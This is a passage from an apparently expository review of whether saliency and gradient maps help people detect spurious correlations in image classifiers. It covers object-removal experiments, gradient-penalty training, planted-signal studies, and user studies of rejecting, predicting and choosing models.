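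Plumb and colleagues measured the effect of such edits by covering the people in every image that contains both a racket and a person. The prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. Unedited photographs supported the result, since the network detected 86.6% of rackets in images with people and only 41.2% in images without them.

They repeated this for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. In one pair, a tie and a cat, the network treated the cat as evidence against a tie. Another pair was a toothbrush and a person. People are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the whole collection, so counting which objects appear together would have missed this pair. The measurement needs an outline of every object, and a person still has to decide which of the 29 dependencies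 are faults.

Editing an image to remove an object can give misleading results. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a picture of a garden spider in which a network recognised the spider itself and "spider web" in the background. When the researchers masked the spider, the network recognised "garden spider" in the background instead. The same happened when they replaced the spider with background before applying the mask, which suggests that the mask caused the answer. This is one image, but it is a good reason to try more than one way of removing an object.

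The size of the edit also affects the classifier's scores. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), masking the regions that people had marked as evidence lowered a classifier's scores much more than masking random regions of the same area. Masking the entire image lowered them further. A tester should therefore compare the effect of removing the suspected object with that of removing an equally large patch elsewhere.

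Adding the object is a useful complement to removing it. If pasting a person into a photo of an empty tennis court makes the network predict a racket, a hole in the image can't have caused the change. A visible seam around the person could still affect the prediction, so the tester should also paste in something irrelevant, such as a bench.

### Training on the map

Developers can also build the expected region into the training. Ross and colleagues did this in 2017 with a method called *Right for the Right Reasons*, which penalises large gradients where the model should not be looking. In simplified form, the training minimises

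prediction loss + λ × sum of (derivative)² over all pixels outside the expected region

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In a linear classifier, reducing the penalty to zero removes the influence of those pixels completely.

In a neural network, the penalty can fall without the pixel losing any influence on the score. The one-pixel watermark that a supplier could hide from the gradient map is an example. In its plain form, it has a derivative of 5, which adds 25λ to the loss. In its disguised form, it changes the cat score just as much but has a derivative of zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. The score could not depend on the watermark if the derivative were zero at every possible brightness of the pixel, but the penalty applies only at the brightness values that occur in the training images. Training could therefore satisfy the penalty by flattening the network's response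 around those values, even if nobody intended to hide the watermark.

The example shows what can happen, but not what training usually does. Plumb and colleagues provide some evidence on the practical effect. They compared several ways of correcting networks that relied on the wrong object, including the gradient penalty, by measuring the difference in accuracy between images with and without the misleading object. This difference should shrink as reliance falls. Among the earlier methods, only two that train on additional edited images shrank it substantially, and the gradient penalty was not one of them.

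*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a saliency map in the reward for training a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. People draw a box around the part of the picture needed to answer each question. The model generates eight answers, and the training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether it has the required format, and what share of the saliency map lies inside the box. Unlike a gradient map, this map adds up the direct contributions of each image patch to the words of the answer, counting only information that passes through the model's written reasoning.

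For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The same training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so more than half of the rise doesn't require the reward. The reward also improved average accuracy on nine question-answering benchmarks by 1.5 points.

It is less clear whether the improved maps show that the model now relies on the right region, because Gong and colleagues measured the improvement with the same kind of map that they had rewarded. They tested whether these maps were faithful by deleting and inserting pixels, but on a smaller model without the new training. The maps also leave out indirect contributions, which Gong and colleagues expect to be minor. Training that rewards only direct contributions could make the indirect ones more important, because the model could keep using the background through them.

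A map used as a training target is therefore good evidence that the training met its target, but weak evidence of what the model relies on. Even without such training, a dark corner likely means either that the model doesn't use the corner or that the gradient misses its influence. The training makes both more likely, and the map doesn't show which is true. A developer who has trained on gradients can still compute integrated gradients, which would expose the flattened watermark, but tests that the training didn't optimise give more direct evidence. For the tennis-racket network, the developer could check whether accuracy on unedited photographs of rackets without people has risen from 41.2%.

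## Can a map reveal a wrong association that nobody suspected?

Maps have exposed at least one shortcut that nobody was looking for. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier of everyday photographs recognised many horses by a copyright tag. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, the collection the classifier had learned from. Other researchers had used this collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the problem. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the team removed the tag, and it classified a photograph of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

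Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a map for every horse photograph, shrank the maps to a common size and used a program to group similar ones. In some groups the maps were bright on the horse and rider, and in others on the tag. A person then had to look at only a few groups instead of hundreds of maps.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method is equivalent to gradient times input in piecewise linear networks, but the horse classifier was an older kind of program, so the equivalence doesn't apply. The discovery shows that inspecting maps can reveal a wrong association that nobody suspected, but it doesn't show that a plain gradient map would have marked the tag.

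The circumstances were also favourable. Anyone could see the tag once a map pointed to it, and many of the inspected photographs contained it.

### Three planted signals

Adebayo and colleagues, whose spurious score measures how often adding a signal changes a model's answer, tested maps under harder conditions. They imagine an engineer who is given a network for detecting knee arthritis and has to decide whether a hospital can use it. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), which includes this work, describes two options. The engineer could guess a list of possible signals and test each one, or look at maps of ordinary images and hope that something seems wrong.

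The researchers used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty class. They counted the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as non-visible.

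The spurious score confirmed which networks relied on a planted signal and which relied on none of the three. The researchers then compared maps using SSIM, in three ways:

- **Known signal.** They compared a spurious network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score means that someone who suspects the signal can confirm it.
- **Unknown signal.** They compared maps from a spurious and a normal network for images without the signal. A high score means that ordinary images give the engineer no warning.
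- **False alarm.** They compared maps from a spurious and a normal network for images with the signal. A high score means that a viewer might accuse the normal network of relying on it.

They also compared the normal network's maps with the ideal map. These are the scores for plain gradients:

| Comparison | Signal | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
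| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Unknown signal | Tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Unknown signal | Blur | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Normal network's map and ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify the scale by pointing out that two unrelated images usually score well below 0.1.

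They conclude that maps can confirm a visible signal the viewer already suspects, but work poorly for the blur even when the viewer suspects it, and that no method they tested reliably reveals an unknown signal. They also warn about false alarms. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored about the same as plain gradients. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag, scoring 0.81 on the hand X-rays, but its maps from spurious and normal networks were also the most alike.

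### What the similarity scores leave open

A map that resembles the ideal one is poor evidence that the network uses the tag, as a comparison of the known-signal scores with the last row of the table shows. On the hand X-rays, a network that relied on the tag scored 0.65 against the ideal map, and a network that ignored the tag scored 0.56. On the dog photographs the order was reversed, with 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't.

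One possible reason is that the normal network's gradient really is large on the tag. Clark and colleagues found that other attribution methods gave a watermark high importance whether or not the network had learned to use it. Another is that SSIM is higher for maps that are dark in the same places. In a window where both maps are black, both factors of the formula equal 1. Two maps that are black over the same 60% of the image and unrelated elsewhere would score about 0.6. An ideal map that marks only a small tag is black almost everywhere, so any faint map will match much of it.

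The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat a high score as the bad result, because it means that the spurious network's maps look normal. The plain gradient scores for the tag are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.42, which are weak or just above weak on their scale. The scores for the blur are lower, so by this measure the blur should be easier to notice than the tag. Yet the researchers conclude that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. Neither the longer version of their study nor the thesis explains how this conclusion fits the scale.

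To interpret this result, we need to know how similar the maps from two *normal* networks are when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. If the similarity is typically 0.37, the spurious network's maps differ from a normal network's no more than another normal network's do, and the conclusion holds. If it is typically 0.8, the tag has changed the maps a great deal, even on images that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each type from different starting weights, so they could have measured this, but they report only averages of the comparisons in the table.

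In the thesis, Adebayo trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, then trained it again after flipping a tenth of the labels. Maps of the same image from the two networks had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method and the image. If maps from normal X-ray networks were that similar, a score of 0.37 would be unusually low. But the task and the network were different, so these figures don't establish how similar maps from normal X-ray networks are.

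Another result in the thesis suggests that the scale means little. Using pictures of clothing, Adebayo compared plain gradient maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from one trained on handwritten digits. The similarity was 0.70, which is moderate on the scale. But the rank correlation between the same maps was 0.001, so the two networks' rankings of which pixels mattered most were almost unrelated.

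Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues, tested the unknown-signal measure on maps they built by hand. The task was to tell hearts from ovals in simple drawings, and the planted signal was a stripe. In the ideal maps for a spurious network, all the brightness lay on the stripe, or on its usual place when an image of the affected class lacked it. The ideal maps for a normal network marked the shape. The ideal maps scored 0.991 on the measure, and maps of pure noise scored 0.996. Because the measure gives a perfect method and a useless one nearly the same score, it can't show which methods would alert an engineer to an unknown signal.

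The stabilising constants in the SSIM formula could explain why unrelated noise had such a surprisingly high score. For values between 0 and 1, the constant C2 is usually 0.0009. If two unrelated noise maps each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the second factor of the formula is 0.0009 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0009), or about 0.04. If the standard deviation is only 0.003, the factor is about 0.98. The score therefore depends on how a program scales the maps, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the scaling is the same.

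There is still good reason to think Adebayo and colleagues are right about the engineer. The unknown-signal measure compares two networks, but the engineer has only one. Even if the spurious network's maps differ greatly from normal ones, the engineer doesn't know what normal ones look like, and couldn't tell from an odd map of an ordinary hand X-ray that the network relies on a hospital tag. Similarity scores can't show whether people notice anything.

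### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. The participants saw the output of a network that identifies dog breeds and rated how likely they would be to recommend deploying it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

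Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw concept scores, which estimate how strongly a class depends on a feature that the tester has specified with example images, such as floppy ears. A third set saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, and a control set saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the researchers report a statistically significant result:

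| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Nothing (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious network without a warning. When warned, only the people with concept scores rejected it, and those scores include the spurious signal only if the tester thought of it beforehand. For someone in the engineer's position, this result is more direct evidence than any of the similarity scores.

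However, the maps do seem to have made people slightly more doubtful about the spurious network, though not enough to reject it. People who saw the maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a 3, whether or not they had been warned. In the unwarned control group, both networks got a 4. A one-point difference is weak evidence, though, because the warned control group rated the spurious network above the normal one after seeing only the predictions.

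The warning also didn't help the people with maps. If the signal had been plain in the maps and people had only needed to know what to look for, the median should have dropped below 3. The study used SmoothGrad, so plain gradient maps, which are grainier, might give a different result, but there is no obvious reason to expect a better one.

### Evidence in the maps that people can't see

People may miss a signal because the maps contain no trace of it, or because the trace is too subtle to notice. To find out which, Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to use the maps to tell networks that had learned a spurious signal from normal ones.

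For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. The second classifier learned from maps of 70 networks of each kind. The researchers then tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using images it hadn't seen either. Guessing would be right half the time. The networks classified shapes, in either flat drawings or computer-generated 3D scenes, and the maps showed integrated gradients. The signals were a small square in the top left corner, a stripe, and noise over the entire image:

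| Signal | Flat drawings, all images | Flat drawings, unaffected classes without the signal | 3D scenes, all images | 3D scenes, unaffected classes without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The columns for unaffected classes show that, for the 3D scenes, the second classifier identified the spurious networks almost every time, even from maps in which a person would see nothing unusual. If the researchers had planted the square on cubes, for example, these would be maps of spheres without a square. The classifier also recognised networks that relied on the noise, which has no location that a map could mark.

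The experiment shows that the maps contain traces of a network's training that people can't see, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients can find unknown signals. The second classifier learned from 70 networks already known to rely on the signal in question, which is far more information than the engineer has. The spurious and normal networks had also learned from different images, so the classifier could have picked up any side effect of that difference. To use the traces, an engineer would need a collection of comparable networks and a suspicion about what to plant in them.

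In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) studied a wider range of faults by testing whether visualisation methods produce different pictures for anomalous networks than for normal ones. The anomalies included planted backdoors, which are trigger patterns that change a network's answer. The methods detected starkly anomalous networks but struggled with subtler ones. They also often failed to identify the images that cause the abnormal behaviour, such as those with a spurious cue. The second failure matters more when auditing a classifier with maps, because a person could work out what is wrong from the images that contain the cue.

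### Patches in the image and patches that are missing

A map is most likely to reveal an unsuspected association when the signal is a small patch in the image. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. In nine out of ten photographs, cats had a red patch and dogs a blue one. The network was right on 96.5% of test images with the same pattern, but on only 54% when the patch colours were random. They report that gradient saliency and their own method both identified the patch.

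Kroeger and Bindschaedler's method sorts the network's internal values at several layers into clusters, rather than drawing maps, and records which clusters each image passes through. Of 10,000 images, 4,578 followed one route, and all but two of those had a blue patch. Another 4,572 followed a second route, and all but five had a red patch. The routes showed that the patch's colour decided the answer. A gradient map could show that the patch mattered, but a bright patch looks the same in it on a cat as on a dog. As with the groups of horse maps, though, a person still has to look at the images in each group and recognise what they have in common. Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew to count patch colours because they had added the patches themselves.

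It is less obvious what a map will show when the patch is absent. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook, has an experiment on this. One network learned to tell cats from cars in small photographs, with 300 training images of each. A second network learned from the same photographs after Birchfield had added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every car. The second network was right on 98% of test images with the square but only 63% of those without it. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map lay exactly where the square belongs:

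| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The square covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, so a random point would fall inside it about 2% of the time. A bright white square would be an obvious cause of false alarms, but the normal network produced none (first row).

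The last row is the most favourable result for an engineer who suspects nothing. On more than half of the ordinary photographs, the gradient map was brightest in an apparently empty corner. An engineer who saw this repeatedly would have good reason to investigate that corner. As with the null blocks in BlockMNIST, the network has learned to use that location, so its pixels affect the score even when the square is missing.

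The result doesn't hold for all absent signals. When Google PAIR trained a network with watermarks on half of the cats, the network's maps rarely had a bright corner for the unwatermarked cats it misclassified. Birchfield's square was on every car and always in the same place, which probably made the network depend on it more. If the square had appeared in a random position, no particular corner would have lit up. Birchfield's experiment also compares just one network of each kind, and it comes from a book that Birchfield says an AI model largely wrote, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

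Even a map that marks the right part of an image can't show what is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) get around this by drawing the map on the training images. Their example is a network that has seen cows mostly on grass and mistakes a cow in the desert for a camel. An ordinary map of the desert photograph can't highlight grass, because there is none in it, but a map of the training photographs could.

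Their method first finds the training images that most affected the answer. For the test image and for each training image, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It then measures how closely the two gradients agree:

similarity = (training gradient · test gradient) ÷ (length of training gradient × length of test gradient)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A value near 1 means a training step on one image would also have lowered the loss on the other, and a value near −1 means it would have raised it. Finally, the program differentiates this similarity with respect to the *training* image's pixels and draws the result on that image. The map is an input gradient of the similarity instead of a class score.

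Bacha and George report that their maps revealed patch shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed. The approach requires the training images, which the buyer of a finished classifier may not have. The choice of test image probably matters too, since Adebayo and colleagues found that a list of influential training images exposes a signal only if the user starts from a test image that contains it. Starting from a mistake, such as the cow in the desert, might avoid this problem, because the training images that caused the mistake may show what the network was relying on.

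### How many images to look at

For ordinary maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected signal and computing the map for the class associated with that signal. Someone who suspects nothing can't choose the images or the class this way and has to find the right combination by chance.

The chance of that depends on how common the signal is. If a share p of the images contains it, a random sample of n images includes at least one such image with a probability of

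1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The horse tag was in about a fifth of the horse photographs, so a random sample of ten would include a tagged one 89% of the time. If a signal is in only 1% of the images, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 300 images. A person also has to notice the signal in the map, so the chance of finding it is at most this high. Sorting the maps into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, makes it practical to cover 300 images or more.

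Automatic grouping can also miss wrong associations. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts. It separated the hospital tag from its surroundings in only a quarter of the images they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur. If the method never isolates the tag, the tag won't be among the concepts a person reviews.

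The signals that maps have exposed are visible to a person, occupy a small part of the image, and are usually present in the images inspected. Birchfield's white square didn't meet the last condition, and maps exposed it only because it had a fixed position. Looking at more maps helps with a rare tag, because one of the images will eventually contain it. It helps much less with a blurred background or a scanner's texture, which could be present in every image inspected. The map would at most show brightness spread over the background, without indicating that the blur was the reason.

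## Do people judge a model better when they are shown the maps?

People can use maps to decide whether to reject a classifier, predict its answer for a new image, choose between two models, or judge whether a particular answer is right. Researchers have tested all four uses, and maps that help with one can be useless for another. To measure how much the maps help, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same images and answers without the maps, and several studies don't have one.

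### Rejecting a faulty model

In the best-known success, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from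 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

The explanations came from LIME, which scores whole regions of a photograph, so the result doesn't show that grainy gradient maps would have worked as well. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students could have noticed the snow just by looking at the two mistakes again, since 12 had already noticed it, although this probably doesn't account for the whole rise to 25.

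Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran a similar test with gradient maps. They first checked that the maps can reveal when a network relies on the background. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell the animals apart. The network still distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time when shown backgrounds with no animal. Its plain gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.62 with an ideal map that marked only the background, and 0.83 with one that also reflected how strongly the network responded to each part of the empty background.

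The researchers then asked 54 people to judge a different network, which identified ten dog breeds. In the spurious version, each breed had its own background in the training images, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% said they had experience with machine learning. They played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the network's answers and maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

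| Maps | Normal network, median | Normal network, mean | Spurious network, median | Spurious network, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

Participants also gave a reason for each rating. For the normal network, 30% of those with plain gradient maps and 40% of those with SmoothGrad maps said the map highlighted the part of the image they expected. For the spurious network, most participants with each method said the map did not. Most people had therefore noticed something wrong with the maps, but some still recommended the model.

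Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify faulty models from the maps. That seems too strong for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, since the median rating was two points lower for the spurious network and participants cited the maps as their reason. The conclusion is fair for integrated gradients, where the spurious network had a slightly higher mean rating.

The photographs may have caused some of the doubt. Every beagle stood in front of a canyon, which could have seemed odd even without a map, and this study had no group without maps. The later study of 200 people had such a group, and it found that the maps lowered a spurious network's median rating by only one point.

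Participants had less trouble rejecting networks with other faults. They gave median ratings of 1 or 2 to a network trained on random labels and also rejected one whose final layer had random weights. They based these decisions mostly on the networks' wrong answers, not on the maps. The spurious network is harder to catch this way because the researchers tested it on images with the same backgrounds as in training, so most of its answers were probably right.

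### Predicting what the model will answer

Someone who understands what a classifier relies on should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested maps this way on 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw maps while studying, but nobody saw maps of the new images. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a photograph, computed without using the classifier.

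There were three tasks, with about 240 people in each and about 30 in each group. In the first, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, it distinguished leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the wolves and the foxes, half of the model's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help in predicting them. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, with an asterisk for results significantly better than no maps:

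| Maps shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching regions, without using the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

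The wolf task is the most similar to checking what a classifier has learned, because the model relied on snow rather than the animal. Plain gradient maps improved people's predictions by only 4 points on this task, which could be chance, while Grad-CAM improved them by 21. On the leaves, plain gradients did slightly better than Grad-CAM. The best method may depend on the size of the evidence, since snow covers large areas, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse patches, while the veins and edges of a leaf are fine details.

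None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the evidence is, such as on an ear, but not what it is, such as the ear's shape. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the foxes' regions were very similar. But there were only three tasks, so the foxes could have been harder for some other reason.

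They also compared each method's usefulness with its faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. But the methods also differ in how clear their maps look, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the correctness of the explanation while keeping its appearance the same. Their data were curves, not images. Each of 200 participants predicted whether a simulated classifier would put a curve in class A or class B. The curves rose and fell at random, and each contained one added peak (class A) or valley (class B). A coloured highlight marked the part of the curve that determined the class. In some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the right place.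 Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it:

| Overlap of highlight and true location | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a highlight with 70% overlap was almost useless, and reducing the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The study was too small to show whether 85% overlap is worse than 100%. Even with a perfect highlight, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and many of the others scored close to chance. The highlight showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the direction of the bump mattered, much as someone shown a fox's ear has to work out what matters about the ear.

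The 70% figure probably doesn't apply to photographs. If a highlight on a cat is off by a third, a viewer can still see that it is meant to mark the cat, but an unfamiliar curve has no recognizable object to guide the viewer. Baer and colleagues chose curves because people can't rely on visual intuition with them.

The simulated classifier also always followed the right rule, so an accurate highlight marked both what the classifier used and what mattered for the task. To spot a shortcut, a person has to recognise when a map accurately shows a model relying on something irrelevant to the task. Baer and colleagues leave that case for later work.

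### Choosing between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people choose the better of two models, using text classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was trained on the original posts, and the second on a version without many of the words that would be misleading elsewhere, such as author names. The first was more accurate on the usual test set, at 94.0% against 88.6%, but on web pages about the same subjects it was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. Online workers who saw the most important words for a few documents were good at picking the second classifier, despite its lower test accuracy.

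This task is easier with text than with images, because a highlighted word shows both where the evidence is and what it is. If the highlighted word is an author's name, readers can easily see that it is a poor reason to classify a post as atheist.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried the task with images. They trained two networks to detect trains and buses, one on correctly labelled pictures and the other on pictures in which cars, vans and trucks replaced the trains and buses. Participants with some experience of machine learning studied 32 examples with both networks' answers. They then chose which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images, and which one a company should deploy under each of three priorities.

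In a second task, the participants predicted whether the properly trained network's answer would change when a large rectangle in the image was blurred. Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the test images as well:

| Maps | When shown | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
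| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| "Oracle" | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| "Oracle" | Throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of these results differs significantly from the one without maps after a correction for the number of comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.0083. The drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad throughout came closest (p = 0.010). The rise to 80.0% had a p-value of 0.074.

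The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, with 43people split among seven groups, or about six per group. Even if all participants were equally able, maps would have to improve accuracy by about 21 percentage points for a comparison this small to detect the improvement four times out of five. That is as large as the biggest effect that Colin and colleagues found. The published margins of error, about 10 points either way, were also calculated as if the 90 answers from a group of six people were independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, including for the apparent harm from SmoothGrad.

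Despite the small groups, the results for the "oracle" maps show that a map can contain the information a person needs and still be hard to interpret. Im and colleagues drew these maps by simple rules to reveal the answer. If a network detected a train or bus, its map marked a vehicle when there was one in the image. If the network detected neither, its map marked some other object. When the two networks agreed, the more confident one got the brighter map. The difference between the two maps therefore always showed which network to choose. Someone who had worked this out could have answered all 12 image questions correctly, but people who saw these maps throughout answered only 75.6% correctly.

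The oracle maps seemed to help people describe the models. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned how one of the networks behaved on cars, compared with one of six people without maps and three of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. But knowing this didn't lead to significantly better choices on individual images.

### Catching single errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether individual answers from an ImageNet classifier were correct. Everyone saw the image, the answer and the classifier's confidence, and most groups saw something more. One group got a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. Another saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table gives the share of correct judgements for a broad range of ImageNet classes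 and for dog breeds only:

| Shown in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

*Extremal perturbation* searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class. On the dog breeds, people who saw these maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's answer and confidence.

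The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the test images, and half of those were photographs that the researchers had altered to fool it. To estimate the benefit in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, people shown the maps were then correct about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people shown only the classifier's confidence. But maps that highlighted the conspicuous object helped about as much as the real ones. The benefit may therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from anything the maps revealed about the classifier.

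Maps are poorly suited to judging whether a classifier's answer is right, because they often highlight the main object either way. If a classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the map marks the bird, just as it would if the answer were correct. Three photographs of lorikeets are more useful, because the viewer can see that their colours differ from the bee-eater's. With dog breeds, even photographs of the predicted breed can mislead, since a layperson may not notice how it differs from the correct one.

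Nguyen and colleagues planned to include plain gradients and integrated gradients, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. This is some evidence that plain gradient maps don't help people catch errors, though much weaker evidence than a full test would give.

They also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar training images were right 76.7%. The groups are very small, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes Grad-CAM more useful for this task.

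*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three images with maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on the class, and judged which of six more images it would classify correctly.

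The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Judgements about single images were wrong 37%, 39% and 40% of the time, in the same order. Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods for estimating accuracy, but for judging single images it was significantly better only than LIME. Its advantage may come partly from the display, because the photograph was clearly visible under the Grad-CAM maps, faint under LIME and absent under guided backpropagation. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

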